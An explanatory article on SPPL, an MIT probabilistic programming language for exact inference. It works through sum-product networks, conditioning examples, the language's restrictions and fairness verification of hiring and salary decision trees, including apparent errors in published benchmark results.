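# SPPL, the Sum-Product Probabilistic Language: exact inference and the verification of fairness

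## What SPPL is for and who made it

SPPL, the Sum-Product Probabilistic Language, is a programming language for describing uncertain situations and computing exact probabilities about them. Feras Saad, Martin Rinard and Vikash Mansinghka developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published it in 2021. Its best-known use is to check whether a program that makes decisions about people treats two groups alike. For example, an employer might want to know whether a program that screens job applicants favours men even though it never reads an applicant's sex.

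Answering that question requires comparing two probabilities, a man's chance of being hired and a woman's. Both depend on who applies as well as on the program's rule, so reading the code is not enough. Suppose the program hires every applicant with at least five years of unbroken work experience and rejects everyone else. The rule doesn't mention sex. But if 60% of the men who apply have five unbroken years and only 40% of the women do, perhaps because more of the women took time out to raise children, a woman's chance of being hired is two-thirds of a man's. In another trade, the figures might be 60% and 57%, and the same program would give a woman 95% of a man's chance.

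A tester needs the decision program (the program under test) and a population model that describes the applicants precisely enough to compute with. In SPPL, the tester writes both as parts of one probabilistic program.

### Probabilistic programs and inference

*Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) defines a probabilistic program as a standard computer program with an extra instruction for drawing random values. The hiring example takes only a few lines. In the simplified notation below, ~ means "draw at random, with these probabilities".

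```
sex ~ {woman: 0.5, man: 0.5}
if sex == woman:
    five_years ~ {yes: 0.4, no: 0.6}
else:
    five_years ~ {yes: 0.6, no: 0.4}

if five_years == yes:
    hire = yes
else:
    hire = no
```

The lines above the gap are the population model and the lines below it are the decision program. Each run produces one imaginary applicant and one decision. Together, the two parts define a probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of sex, experience and decision. The probability of getting a woman with five years' experience, whom the program hires, is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For a man with the same experience, it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

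Inference means computing probabilities from such a program. The overall chance that the program hires an applicant, for instance, is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Most questions about fairness also involve conditioning, which restricts the distribution to the cases where some event holds and rescales it so that the total is 1. Take the question of how likely it is that a successful applicant is a woman. Only the successful cases count, and they have a total probability of 0.5, so the answer is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

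$$P(X = x \mid Z = z) = \frac{P(X = x,\ Z = z)}{P(Z = z)}$$

Here X is what we want to know (the applicant's sex) and Z is what we already know (the decision). The August 2021 MIT News article *Exact symbolic artificial intelligence for faster, better assessment of AI fairness* gives some realistic questions of this form, such as how likely a qualified candidate from an underrepresented group is to get a job, and whether immigrants and non-immigrants of the same socioeconomic status have different chances of a loan recommendation.

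The figure of 0.4 above comes from exact inference, which calculates it from the numbers in the program with no sampling error. The result is still wrong about the real applicants if those numbers are inaccurate. Approximate inference returns an estimate or a pair of bounds. The simplest version would run the program 1,000 times, keep the about 500 runs that end in a hire, and calculate the share of women among them. That share would be near 40%, but one batch might give 38% and the next 42%.

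A program this small doesn't need sampling, but in larger programs the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum or an integral over every possible outcome of the random choices, and computing it quickly becomes impractical. Saad notes that even drawing exact samples from a conditioned program is generally intractable, and that many approximate methods avoid the problem by never computing the denominator. In likelihood weighting, for example, the computer runs the program many times, weights each run by how well it fits the known facts, and takes a weighted average. The average converges on the true value as the number of runs grows, but for any fixed number of runs it is usually somewhat biased.

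In many applications an error of a percentage point or two does no harm, but much smaller errors can distort a fairness check because it divides one probability by another. For example, if a program selects 2.0% of women and 2.5% of men for a competitive job, the ratio is 0.80. Simulating 5,000 women and 5,000 men would leave a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points in each rate. If the women's rate came out too low by that much and the men's too high, the estimated ratio would be 1.8 / 2.7, or 0.67, which suggests a serious disparity. If the errors fell the other way, it would be 2.2 / 2.3, or 0.96, which suggests almost none. The effect depends on the size of the error relative to the probability, so with selection rates of 40% and 50%, the same errors would move the ratio only between 0.79 and 0.81.

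The typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many, or half a million applicants of each sex in this case. Estimates for narrow groups need even more samples. If qualified women make up 1% of the simulated population, a sampler that keeps only them discards 99 of every 100 runs.

Conditioning can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to sample size. A continuous quantity, such as an exact height, takes any single value with probability zero, so conditioning on that value with Bayes' rule means dividing by zero. Programming languages commonly use probability densities instead, which measure how concentrated probability is around a point. Saad shows that this substitution can fail on a very simple program that draws a number from the standard bell curve and then observes that its square is 4. The number must be 2 or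 −2, and by symmetry each has probability one half. A common method for combining densities with ordinary probabilities gives each value a "probability" of 2. Some inference systems fail on such a program without warning. Fairness questions typically avoid this problem because they condition on events with positive probability, such as "the applicant is a woman", for which Bayes' rule works.

### Sum-product networks

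SPPL gets exact answers by storing distributions in a form that makes the arithmetic fast. The form comes from *Sum-Product Networks* (Poon and Domingos, 2012), work that the two University of Washington computer scientists first presented in 2011. They were addressing a problem of scale. A population with 30 yes-or-no attributes has more than a billion possible combinations, and a direct calculation may have to add up a probability for each. If all 30 attributes were independent, 30 numbers would describe the whole population. Real populations usually fall between these extremes, with some structure that can be used to shorten the calculation.

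A sum-product network is a graph that builds a complicated probability distribution out of simple ones. The leaves at the bottom each describe a single variable. A product node combines independent parts by multiplying their probabilities. A sum node mixes weighted alternatives, as when a population is 50% one kind of person and 50% another. Sums and products can stack to any depth, and several parts of the graph can share the same piece.

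One of the small networks in the paper has two yes-or-no variables, A and B in the table below, and a single sum node over three groups. Within each group, A and B are independent.

| Group | Weight | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

To find the probability of A, one sets every leaf for B to 1, because B can take any value, and works upwards: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. A second pass with the B leaves restored gives the probability of A and B together: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.168. Dividing the second result by the first gives the probability of B given A, about 0.24. The calculation doesn't require sampling or listing all the combinations.

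Poon and Domingos prove that such a calculation gives the right answer, with each pass taking time proportional to the size of the graph, if the graph meets two conditions. All the alternatives under a sum must concern the same variables, and the parts under a product must be consistent with one another. An easy way to meet the second condition is to ensure that no two parts of a product share a variable.

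Many distributions, however, have no sum-product network of manageable size. Poon and Domingos treated whether compact networks would be good enough for real problems as an empirical question, and their experiments were encouraging. They learned networks from data and used them, among other things, to fill in missing parts of images. With SPPL, a user instead writes a probabilistic program, which SPPL translates into an extended kind of sum-product network called a sum-product expression.

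### The authors and their claims

Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka released a preprint on SPPL in October 2020. The finished paper appeared in June 2021 at PLDI, a leading research conference on programming languages. The conference programme lists all three as affiliated with MIT. The software is open source and runs in Python.

Saad, the first author, was then a doctoral student and now works at Carnegie Mellon University, where the 2026 paper on conditioning continues this line of research. Mansinghka was the senior author. According to MIT's staff profile, *Vikash Mansinghka*, he is a principal research scientist in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences and leads the Probabilistic Computing Project, which tries to build probability into the basic components of software and hardware. Rinard is a professor of computer science at MIT whose interests range from program analysis to software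 reliability. MIT CSAIL's *MIT professor Martin Rinard receives 2025 SIGSOFT Outstanding Research Award* reports that he won partly for pioneering approximate computing, which deliberately gives up some accuracy to save time or energy, so he is in one respect an unexpected co-author for a paper on exact answers. Rinard and Mansinghka still publish together, most recently in *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026), which has eleven authors.

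Saad and Mansinghka explained the purpose of SPPL in the MIT News article. Mansinghka said that exact inference is "practical, not just theoretically possible" for a large class of probabilistic programs. He added that the group was already applying SPPL to programs learned automatically from real databases, to estimate the probability of rare events, generate synthetic data and flag records that looked anomalous.

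Saad was more guarded, saying that other systems could already answer fairness questions and that SPPL's advantage was speed, which came from specialising in one class of models. That class includes decision trees, which organisations widely use to make automated decisions through a series of simple tests, but not neural networks. Saad acknowledged that rival tools could analyse both kinds of model, though they tended to be slower and to give inexact answers.

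The article, published by MIT's own news office, includes one outside opinion. Jean-Baptiste Tristan, an associate professor at Boston College who had worked on fairness analysis at universities and in industry, credited SPPL with "improved flexibility and trustworthiness" compared with other probabilistic languages on this kind of problem. The claim about trustworthiness is easy to support, because exact inference avoids the sampling error that can distort a ratio. The claim about flexibility is more debatable, because general-purpose languages such as Gen and Pyro accept many programs that SPPL rejects, including some for which only approximate inference methods are known.

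That difference reflects the central trade-off in SPPL's design. Its designers gave up some expressiveness, the range of programs a user can write, so that the language can compute exact probabilities for every program it accepts. A decision tree that tests one attribute at a time fits within the limits, but a scoring rule that adds up several continuous attributes and compares the total with a threshold generally does not. Neural networks consist largely of such sums, so the limits also exclude the large language models behind current chatbots.

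All three authors returned to this trade-off three years later, as part of a larger team. In *GenSQL*, Huot, Ghavami and colleagues (2024) extend SQL, the standard language for querying databases, so that users can query a probabilistic model of a table as well as the table itself. SPPL is one of several systems that can supply the model. They prove that with an exact model, every computation that involves no random sampling returns the exact answer, while results from an approximate model are guaranteed only to converge on the true answer as the amount of computation grows. They conclude that exact models offer the stronger guarantee but can be difficult to obtain for some uses, while approximate ones are more readily available.

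## How SPPL computes an exact answer

SPPL works in three stages. First, it translates a program into a sum-product expression, which is SPPL's extended form of a sum-product network. If the user knows that some event has happened, SPPL then conditions the expression on that event, which produces a second expression. Finally, it answers queries using either expression.

Saad and colleagues provide three commands for working with an expression. `prob` returns the probability of an event, `simulate` draws random samples, and `condition` returns a new expression restricted to the cases where an event holds. All three also work on the new expression, so a user who has conditioned a model on "the applicant is a woman" can ask for her chance of being hired, and then for her chance of having a degree, without translating or conditioning the model again. This can save a lot of time because translation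 is sometimes the slowest stage. In TrueSkill, one of the paper's benchmark models, translation took 3.4 seconds, conditioning 0.7 seconds and a query 0.1 seconds.

### Translating the program

SPPL builds the expression one statement at a time. A random draw adds a leaf, and a product node joins it to the rest of the expression. SPPL unrolls a loop into a sequence of ordinary statements.

SPPL translates an if/else statement into a weighted sum. It first calculates the probability of the test from the expression it has built so far. It then makes two versions of that expression, one conditioned on the test being true and the other on it being false, and translates each branch starting from the matching version. A sum node joins the two results, weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes.

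In the hiring program from the previous section, half of all applicants have five years' experience, so the final if/else becomes a sum with two weights of 0.5. Conditioning changes the mix of applicants to 40% women and 60% men on the "hire" side, and to 60% women and 40% men on the "reject" side. The expression therefore already contains the answer to the earlier question about successful applicants, 0.4.

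Saad and colleagues also show how to translate any valid sum-product expression back into an SPPL program, with sums becoming if/else statements and products becoming sequences of statements. A user can therefore take a sum-product network that other software has learned from data, view it as a program and add to it.

### Conditioning: the student-grades example

Saad and colleagues demonstrate conditioning on a well-known problem about students from two countries with different grading scales. In the simplified notation used earlier, the program is:

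```
country ~ {India: 0.5, USA: 0.5}
if country == India:
    perfect ~ {yes: 0.10, no: 0.90}
    if perfect == yes:
        grade = 10
    else:
        grade ~ uniform(0, 10)
else:
    perfect ~ {yes: 0.15, no: 0.85}
    if perfect == yes:
        grade = 4
    else:
        grade ~ uniform(0, 4)
```

Here `uniform(0, 10)` means that every grade between 0 and 10 is equally likely. The sum at the top of the expression represents the choice of country. Below it, each country has a sum that represents the choice between perfect and ordinary students.

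Suppose we learn that a student is American with a grade above 3, or is from either country with a grade strictly between 8 and 10. The table shows how this changes the probability of each kind of student.

| Kind of student | Probability before | Share meeting the condition | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, perfect | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| India, ordinary | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
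| USA, perfect | 0.075 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.28 |
| USA, ordinary | 0.425 | 0.25 | 0.10625 | 0.39 |

The condition has a probability of 0.09 + 0.18125 = 0.27125, where 0.18125 is the total for the two American groups. Dividing by 0.27125 gives new country weights of 0.33 for India and 0.67 for the USA. Within the American branch, the weights change from 0.15 and 0.85 to 0.41 and 0.59. SPPL deletes the leaf for perfect Indian students and narrows the grade ranges of the ordinary students to 8–10 in India and 3–4 in the USA. (The paper's printed formula for the final distribution still gives the American range as 0–4. This appears to be a misprint, since the paper's figure and text both give 3–4.)

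The new expression can also be queried. For example, adding the weights of its branches for students with perfect grades gives a 0.28 chance of a perfect grade, up from 0.125 before conditioning. To draw a sample, `simulate` starts at the top, picks one branch at each sum according to the weights, follows every branch of each product and draws a value at each leaf. Every sample meets the condition, so none has to be discarded.

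The paper's Theorem 4.1 states that conditioning always works this way. For any sum-product expression S and any event A that SPPL can express and that has positive probability, the algorithm returns another sum-product expression S′ such that, for every event B,

$$P_{S'}(B) = P_S(B \mid A)$$

A user can therefore condition repeatedly without ever leaving the class of distributions that SPPL handles exactly.

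The theorem doesn't cover observing the exact value of a continuous variable, because that event has probability zero, so SPPL uses a separate procedure. Suppose we learn that a student's grade is exactly 4. An ordinary student has that exact grade with probability zero, while a perfect American student always has it, so the student must be a perfect American. Mixing densities with ordinary probabilities would put the chance of that at about one in three. SPPL gets the right answer by counting how many continuous draws each alternative would need to match exactly and keeping only the alternatives with the lowest count. The procedure doesn't apply to variables that the program calculates from other variables, so it can't handle the earlier example of observing that the square of a random number is 4.

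### Calculated variables and overlapping conditions

A user can condition on ranges of a calculated variable, and SPPL solves for the matching ranges of the original variable. In one example from the paper, a program draws X from a bell curve. It sets Z = −X³ + X² + 6X if X is below 1 and otherwise uses a formula containing a square root. The user then conditions on Z² ≤ 4 and Z ≥ 0.

SPPL simplifies the condition to "Z is between 0 and 2", then works backwards through each formula to find the matching values of X. The first formula gives two ranges, from about −2.17 to −2 and from 0 to about 0.32. The second gives one, from 3.24 to 4.84. The new expression is a weighted sum of three pieces of the original bell curve, one for each range. The weights are about 0.16, 0.49 and 0.35, proportional to the ranges' original probabilities. The same method handles absolute values, exponentials, logarithms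 and reciprocals.

When conditions joined by "or" overlap, adding their probabilities counts some cases twice. Suppose that age and income are independent, that 30% of people are over 50 and that 20% earn less than $20,000. Adding 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.5, which is too high for the probability that a person is over 50 or earns less than $20,000, because some people are in both groups. SPPL would keep the first group whole and restrict the second to people aged 50 or under, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

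Each of these groups is a box, a region defined by a separate range for each variable. SPPL handles more conditions the same way, removing from each box any part that an earlier box covers and splitting what remains into smaller boxes. The conditioned expression is a sum with one product for each box.

The number of boxes can grow quickly. Saad and colleagues prove that m overlapping boxes over h variables split into at most (2m − 1)^h separate boxes, because m boxes have at most 2m edges along each variable's axis, which divide it into at most 2m − 1 intervals. Four boxes over two variables produce at most 49 separate boxes, and four over ten variables could produce up to 282 million, though most conditions need far fewer.

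Simple conditions avoid the problem. According to the paper's Theorem 4.3, conditioning takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the expression if the condition is a single conjunction (a list of requirements joined by "and") on variables that the program draws directly. "The applicant is a woman and has a degree" is such a condition. It describes one box, so SPPL only passes each requirement down to the part of the expression that contains the relevant variable.

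### What a program may not contain

Four restrictions ensure that every valid program has a finite sum-product expression. The paper labels them R1 to R4.

| Restriction | Reason | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| R1: a program may define each variable only once | The parts of a product must not share a variable | `x = x + 1` |
| R2: both branches of an if/else must define the same variables | The alternatives under a sum must concern the same variables | Defining `salary` only for people who are hired |
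| R3: a calculated variable may depend on only one other variable | The distribution of a function of several variables is usually intractable and doesn't break down into sums and products | Adding a test score to an interview score |
| R4: the parameters of distributions and the limits of loops must be constants or random variables with finitely many possible values | Other parameters would require an integral or an infinite sum | Drawing an unknown pass rate from a continuous range, then using it to decide who passes |

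Users can mostly satisfy R1 and R2 by changing how they write the program. For instance, giving the new value of `x` a different name satisfies R1. R3 and R4 exclude families of models. Neural networks and support-vector machines (another common type of classifier) violate R3 because they combine many inputs, and regression models with unknown real-valued coefficients violate R4. SPPL also has no unbounded loops, such as "repeat until the test succeeds". Saad and colleagues point out that most of the excluded models have no tractable method of exact inference anyway. *Sum-Product Loop Programming*, by Pfanschilling, Shindo and colleagues, later introduced a related language that aims to support "for" and "while" loops.

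Users can get around R3 with SPPL's `switch` statement when all but one of the variables involved have a limited number of values. The statement creates a separate branch for each value. If a rule compares years of experience with the rank of an applicant's college, for example, the program can have one branch for each number of years. Within a branch, the number of years is a constant, so the comparison involves only one variable.

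Continuous parameters need a cruder workaround. One of the paper's examples draws an average between 0 and 7 from a continuous distribution, draws a random whole number with that average and no upper limit, and repeats a loop that many times. To make the program valid, the authors divide the range of the average into ten intervals, replace each value with the midpoint of its interval, and rule out 50 or more repetitions.

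SPPL's answer is then exact for the altered program but only approximate for the original. The limit of 50 hardly matters, because so large a number almost never occurs when the average is 7 or less. The intervals introduce more error. In the lowest one, from 0 to 0.7, the altered program fixes the chance of no repetitions at 70%, whereas in the original that chance falls from 100% at 0 to 50% at 0.7. SPPL doesn't estimate this error, but a user can gauge it by rerunning the program with narrower intervals and seeing how much the answer changes.

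### Keeping the expression small

Even a valid program can produce an enormous expression, since each if/else creates two versions of everything before it. SPPL uses three techniques to limit the growth:

- **Factorization** pulls out common parts, as in ordinary algebra. If A is independent of the choice between B and C, then 0.3 × A × B + 0.7 × A × C becomes A × (0.3 × B + 0.7 × C).
- **Deduplication** applies to identical parts that SPPL can't pull out without breaking the rules for sums and products. It stores one copy, which several parts of the graph share.
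- **Memoization** saves the result of a calculation on a shared part so that SPPL doesn't repeat it. The paper's proof of Theorem 4.3 assumes that each node has only one parent, which is no longer true after deduplication. Without saved results, SPPL could end up processing the same part many times.

Saad and colleagues measured the effect of the first two techniques on seven benchmarks, including these four:

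| Benchmark | Nodes without the techniques | Nodes with them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 33 | 27 | 1.2 times |
| Clinical trial | 43,761 | 4,131 | 10.6 times |
| Heart disease | 1,041,235 | 6,257 | 166 times |
| Hierarchical hidden Markov model | about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1,787 | about 1.6 × 10¹³ times |

The biggest savings come from sharing sub-expressions, as the last benchmark shows. It uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a process moving between states that nobody observes directly. Here the process has two states, switches between them with a probability of 20% at each step, and produces two noisy measurements per step. Listing every possible history would double the size of the expression with each step. But the next step depends only on the current state and one setting that stays fixed throughout, so histories with the same values for both can share a sub-expression,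 and the size grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

Some programs lack this structure. SPPL can express any discrete Bayesian network, a standard type of model in which each variable depends directly on certain others. Exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. For some programs, the expression is exponentially large. The linear-time theorem doesn't guarantee fast inference for these programs, because the time is linear in the size of the expression, not the length of the program.

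It's also hard to tell in advance whether a program will be slow. The difficulty of inference in a Bayesian network depends on its treewidth, a measure of how interconnected its variables are, and calculating the treewidth is computationally hard. Saad and colleagues conclude that there is no general way to check beforehand whether even a simple program, with only if/else statements and yes-or-no variables, will have a small expression.

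This seems to conflict with the MIT News article, which says that SPPL lets users check how fast inference will be and so avoid writing slow programs. The two statements are compatible if users check after translation, when they can count the nodes in the expression. Theorem 4.3 implies that simple queries will take time proportional to that number. The paper also reports that SPPL's running time depends on the form of a query and not on the particular data, so one run is a good guide to later ones. But translation involves inference at every if/else and may itself take too long. Users could first translate a small version of the model and see how the number of nodes grows as they add variables.

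### What "exact" means in the software

The documentation describes SPPL's answers as exact. The method is exact, but the numbers SPPL prints are subject to rounding.

Python normally stores decimals as floating-point numbers, which are accurate to about 16 significant digits, so it calculates 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. SPPL also relies on a standard numerical library for the probabilities of bell curves and other continuous distributions, and the library's results are accurate but rounded. SPPL works with the logarithms of probabilities so that very small ones are not rounded to zero.

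Calculated variables can introduce another small error. To solve a condition on a polynomial, SPPL must find where the polynomial equals a certain value. Saad and colleagues use algebra for polynomials of degree two or less and a "semi-symbolic" method for higher degrees. In the published code, this method searches for an algebraic solution for up to five seconds, then switches to a numerical approximation. The limits of −2.17 and 0.32 in the earlier example come from a cubic equation of this kind. A decision tree that only compares an applicant's original attributes with fixed thresholds does not require this step.

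These rounding errors are usually far too small to matter. They typically affect a probability only around the sixteenth decimal place, and could change a verdict only if a result fell almost exactly on the pass mark. By comparison, in the earlier example of a program that selects 2.0% of women and 2.5% of men, simulating 5,000 applicants of each sex left a typical sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points in each rate. The theorems apply to the algorithms as the paper defines them, so they can't rule out a bug in the Python code.

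## Checking a decision program for fairness, step by step

*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verification tool of the same name and the usual way of posing a fairness question to a tool like SPPL. Software engineers prove a program correct for a stated range of inputs, such as all positive whole numbers, and the paper applied the same idea to fairness. A hiring program's inputs are people, so the tester also has to state how common each kind of person is.

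The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the population model.
2. Write the decision program.
3. Choose the groups to compare and the fairness criterion.
4. Choose the tolerance ε, the shortfall the tester is willing to allow.
5. Compute the fairness ratio and check whether it exceeds 1 − ε.
6. Change the earlier choices one at a time and see whether the verdict changes.

SPPL does the arithmetic in steps 5 and 6. The tester makes all the choices.

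### The fairness ratio

In its simplest form, the test compares the rates at which two groups receive the favourable decision:

$$\frac{P(\text{hired} \mid \text{protected group})}{P(\text{hired} \mid \text{everyone else})} > 1 - \varepsilon$$

Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, call this criterion demographic parity. Their paper introduced VeriFair, a rival to FairSquare. A second criterion, equal opportunity, compares only qualified people:

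$$\frac{P(\text{hired} \mid \text{protected group and qualified})}{P(\text{hired} \mid \text{everyone else and qualified})} > 1 - \varepsilon$$

Saad and colleagues use the second formula, which reduces to the first if everyone counts as qualified.

The two criteria can give different results for the same program. Demographic parity detects a gap in hiring rates whatever its cause, including a real difference in skills. Equal opportunity compares only qualified applicants to account for such differences, so its result depends on how the tester defines "qualified". If that definition favours men, the ratio won't reveal the bias.

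The tolerance ε is partly a matter of convention. Under the "80% rule", a guideline for avoiding discrimination in hiring, the ratio should be at least 0.8, so ε is 0.2. Albarghouthi and colleagues use 0.1 in their introductory example and 0.15 in their experiments.

Both formulas are one-sided, so a program that hired women at twice the rate of men would pass. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the FairSquare work, suggests adding a second bound if the aim is similar rates for both groups. When there are several minority groups, Bastani and colleagues require each group's ratio to pass separately.

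### A worked example

Bastani and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a program that offers a job to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years' experience. In their population model, men and women attend equally good colleges, but men average 15 years' experience and women 10. Here is the whole check in the simplified notation used earlier:

```
sex ~ {woman: 0.5, man: 0.5}
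col_rank ~ normal(25, 10)
if sex == man:
    years_exp ~ normal(15, 5)
else:
    years_exp ~ normal(10, 5)

if col_rank <= 5:
    offer = yes
elif years_exp > 5:
    offer = yes
else:
    offer = no

women = condition(sex == woman)
men = condition(sex == man)
ratio = women.prob(offer == yes) / men.prob(offer == yes)
```

The three blocks are the population model, the decision program and the queries. `normal(25, 10)` is a bell curve with mean 25, and the calculation below uses 10 as the standard deviation.

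The program rejects an applicant only if they fail both tests. College rank and experience are independent within each sex, so the chance of failing both is the product of the chances of failing each.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| College ranked below the top five | 0.97725 | 0.97725 |
| Five years' experience or less | 0.02275 | 0.15866 |
| No offer (product of the two) | 0.0222 | 0.1550 |
| Offer | 0.9778 | 0.8450 |

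The fairness ratio is 0.8450 / 0.9778 = 0.864. The program therefore passes with a threshold of 0.80 or 0.85 and fails with 0.90.

The disparity looks larger when we compare rejection rates. The program rejects 15.5% of women and 2.2% of men, so a woman is seven times as likely to be rejected. When most people get the favourable decision, the ratio of acceptance rates can stay close to 1 even if one group is rejected several times as often as the other.

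The next table shows how the ratio responds to other choices, each made separately.

| Choice | Ratio | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.864 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Women average 12 years' experience | 0.942 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The second numbers are variances | 0.987 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Qualified" means a top-25 college | 0.867 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "Qualified" means over five years' experience | 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

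If women's average experience is 12 years, their chance of an offer rises to 0.9211 and the program passes all three thresholds. At an average of 9.7 years, the ratio is 0.849 and the program fails the 0.85 threshold. An employer who had overestimated women's average experience by about four months would wrongly conclude that the program passes at 0.85.

The last row needs no calculation. The program makes an offer to everyone with more than five years' experience, so if "qualified" means having that much experience, every qualified applicant gets an offer. This result doesn't show whether five years is a reasonable requirement.

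### A rule outside SPPL's limits

Albarghouthi and colleagues' hiring example, which Bastani and colleagues adapted for their own, looks similar but can't be expressed in SPPL. In it, members of an ethnic minority attend colleges ranked five places lower on average. The program hires graduates of top-five colleges and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5.

That subtraction combines two continuous variables, which restriction R3 forbids. On a graph of experience against rank, the boundary between hiring and rejection is a sloping line, and no finite set of boxes can exactly fill the region beneath it. The `switch` workaround would require rounding experience to whole years.

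This example can be worked out by hand, because the difference between two independent, normally distributed variables is also normally distributed. The program hires about 19% of the majority and 9% of the minority, a ratio of 0.48. Albarghouthi and colleagues repair it by multiplying experience by five before subtracting the rank, and FairSquare then proves that the ratio exceeds 0.9. Calculated by hand, the new ratio is about 0.95, but the program now hires 87% of the majority and 82% of the minority. It passes largely because it rejects so few people, which would make it little use to an employer with few vacancies.

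### The benchmark programs

For a more realistic test, Albarghouthi and colleagues used the Adult dataset, a collection of census records popular in fairness research. They trained 11 programs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then imagined an employer using the predictions to set salaries, and asked whether women would get the high salary at more than 85% of the rate for men.

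Four of the programs are decision trees called DT4, DT14, DT16 and DT44, after the number of tests each contains. The others are support-vector machines and small neural networks. The team also modified two programs to favour women. In the modified DT16, a woman due to get the low salary has a 15% chance of getting the high one instead.

They ran each of the 13 programs with three population models derived from the same data. In the first, all attributes are independent. The second, Bayes Net 1, is a Bayesian network that lets attributes depend on one another. The third, Bayes Net 2, adds a constraint linking age and education. That makes 39 cases, of which SPPL can handle the 15 that involve decision trees. FairSquare's verdicts on those 15 were:

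| Program | Independent | Bayes Net 1 | Bayes Net 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT4 | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| DT14 | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| DT16 | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| DT16, modified | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| DT44 | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |

None of the four original trees uses a person's sex as an input, yet three are unfair under both Bayesian networks. This can happen because other inputs depend on sex. In the code for Bayes Net 2, women's capital gains average $568 and men's $1,329, both with a wide spread, so any tree that relies on capital gains partly sorts people by sex. A one-line program that gave the high salary to anyone with gains above $5,000 would select about 18% of women and 33% of men, a ratio of 0.56.

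DT14 is the only original tree that passes throughout, but it is the least accurate. It classifies 71% of the training data correctly, compared with 79% for DT4 and DT16 and 82% for DT44. The modified DT16 is more accurate than DT14, at 76%. But the one-sided test can't show whether the modification goes too far. Suppose a tree gives the high salary to 15% of men and 10% of women. Flipping 15% of the women's low-salary decisions raises their rate to 23.5%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's rises from 0.67 to 1.57, and the program passes.

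### Two puzzles in the published results

Saad and colleagues ran SPPL on the 15 decision-tree cases. Fourteen of their verdicts match the table above. The exception is DT4 with the independent population model, which they list as unfair.

That verdict can't be right for the problem as described. If sex is independent of every attribute the tree reads, men and women have the same chance of a high salary and the ratio is exactly 1. Albarghouthi and colleagues claim in their preprint that all programs are fair under independence, which is too broad because a program that reads sex can discriminate directly. The published FairSquare paper limits the claim to programs that don't read sex. DT4 doesn't read it, and both versions of the paper report that FairSquare proved DT4 fair. Bastani and colleagues also report a verdict of "fair" from both FairSquare and VeriFair.

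The most likely explanation is a misprint. Saad and colleagues write that all three tools agreed on every case, which contradicts their table's entry for DT4 if the other tools' published verdicts are correct. The table also appears to contain another error. For every other tree, the programs get longer from the independent model to Bayes Net 1 to Bayes Net 2, but for the modified DT16 the line counts are 62, 58 and 45. Someone may have entered these backwards, because in reverse order each count would be exactly nine lines higher than the corresponding one for the original DT16.

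It's also possible that the SPPL version of the benchmark differs from the original. None of the papers explains the discrepancy. Running the benchmark code that Saad and colleagues archived with their paper should settle it.

The second puzzle is that Saad and colleagues report results for all five trees with Bayes Net 2, even though its extra constraint conflicts with SPPL's limits. The constraint raises a person's age to match their education number, a measure of schooling, whenever that number is greater. This requires comparing two continuous variables, which SPPL can't do exactly, and it defines age twice, which breaks restriction R1.

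They may have rewritten the constraint, for instance by giving education a limited number of values and using `switch`. The line counts are consistent with such a change, because every Bayes Net 2 program is four lines longer than its Bayes Net 1 counterpart once the apparently reversed row is corrected. But the paper doesn't describe a conversion, so this is a guess.

The constraint probably has little effect on the verdicts. In the original model it applies to only about 2% of people, mostly those whose ages, drawn from a bell curve, are implausibly low. All five trees get the same verdict with or without it.

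### What a verdict rests on

A verdict of "fair" depends on the population model, the criterion, the tolerance and how faithfully the tester has copied the deployed program.

Whether DT44 counts as fair depends on the criterion. With Bayes Net 2 as the population, it fails demographic parity. Bastani and colleagues also tested it on the same population for path-specific causal fairness, which allows sex to affect a decision through attributes that the tester considers legitimate grounds for it. They chose years of education as the legitimate attribute, and DT44 passed.

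Copying errors can affect either half of the check. SPPL analyses the tester's SPPL version of the decision program. If the deployed software also fills in missing answers, or a manager overrules some of its decisions, the verdict may not apply to the decisions people receive.

Errors in the population model can be just as easy to make. The FairSquare preprint gives standard deviations in its hiring example but variances in its benchmark code, which makes them easy to confuse when copying the numbers. *Fairness income model in Picat*, a translation of one of SPPL's example notebooks into another programming language, reports absurd ages and capital gains in the SPPL version and suggests that it may have used variances where SPPL expects standard deviations. For age, this would mean a standard deviation of nearly 190 years instead of about 14. The mistake wouldn't explain the verdict on DT4,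 because under independence the ratio is 1 whatever the spread. In the job-offer example, though, confusing the two changes the ratio from 0.864 to 0.987.

The main objection to this approach is that an exact answer about the wrong population is misleading, and its precision may make people trust it more. Even the carefully copied benchmark is unrealistic in places. For example, Bayes Net 2 gives about 45% of women a negative capital gain, even though it has a separate variable for capital losses.

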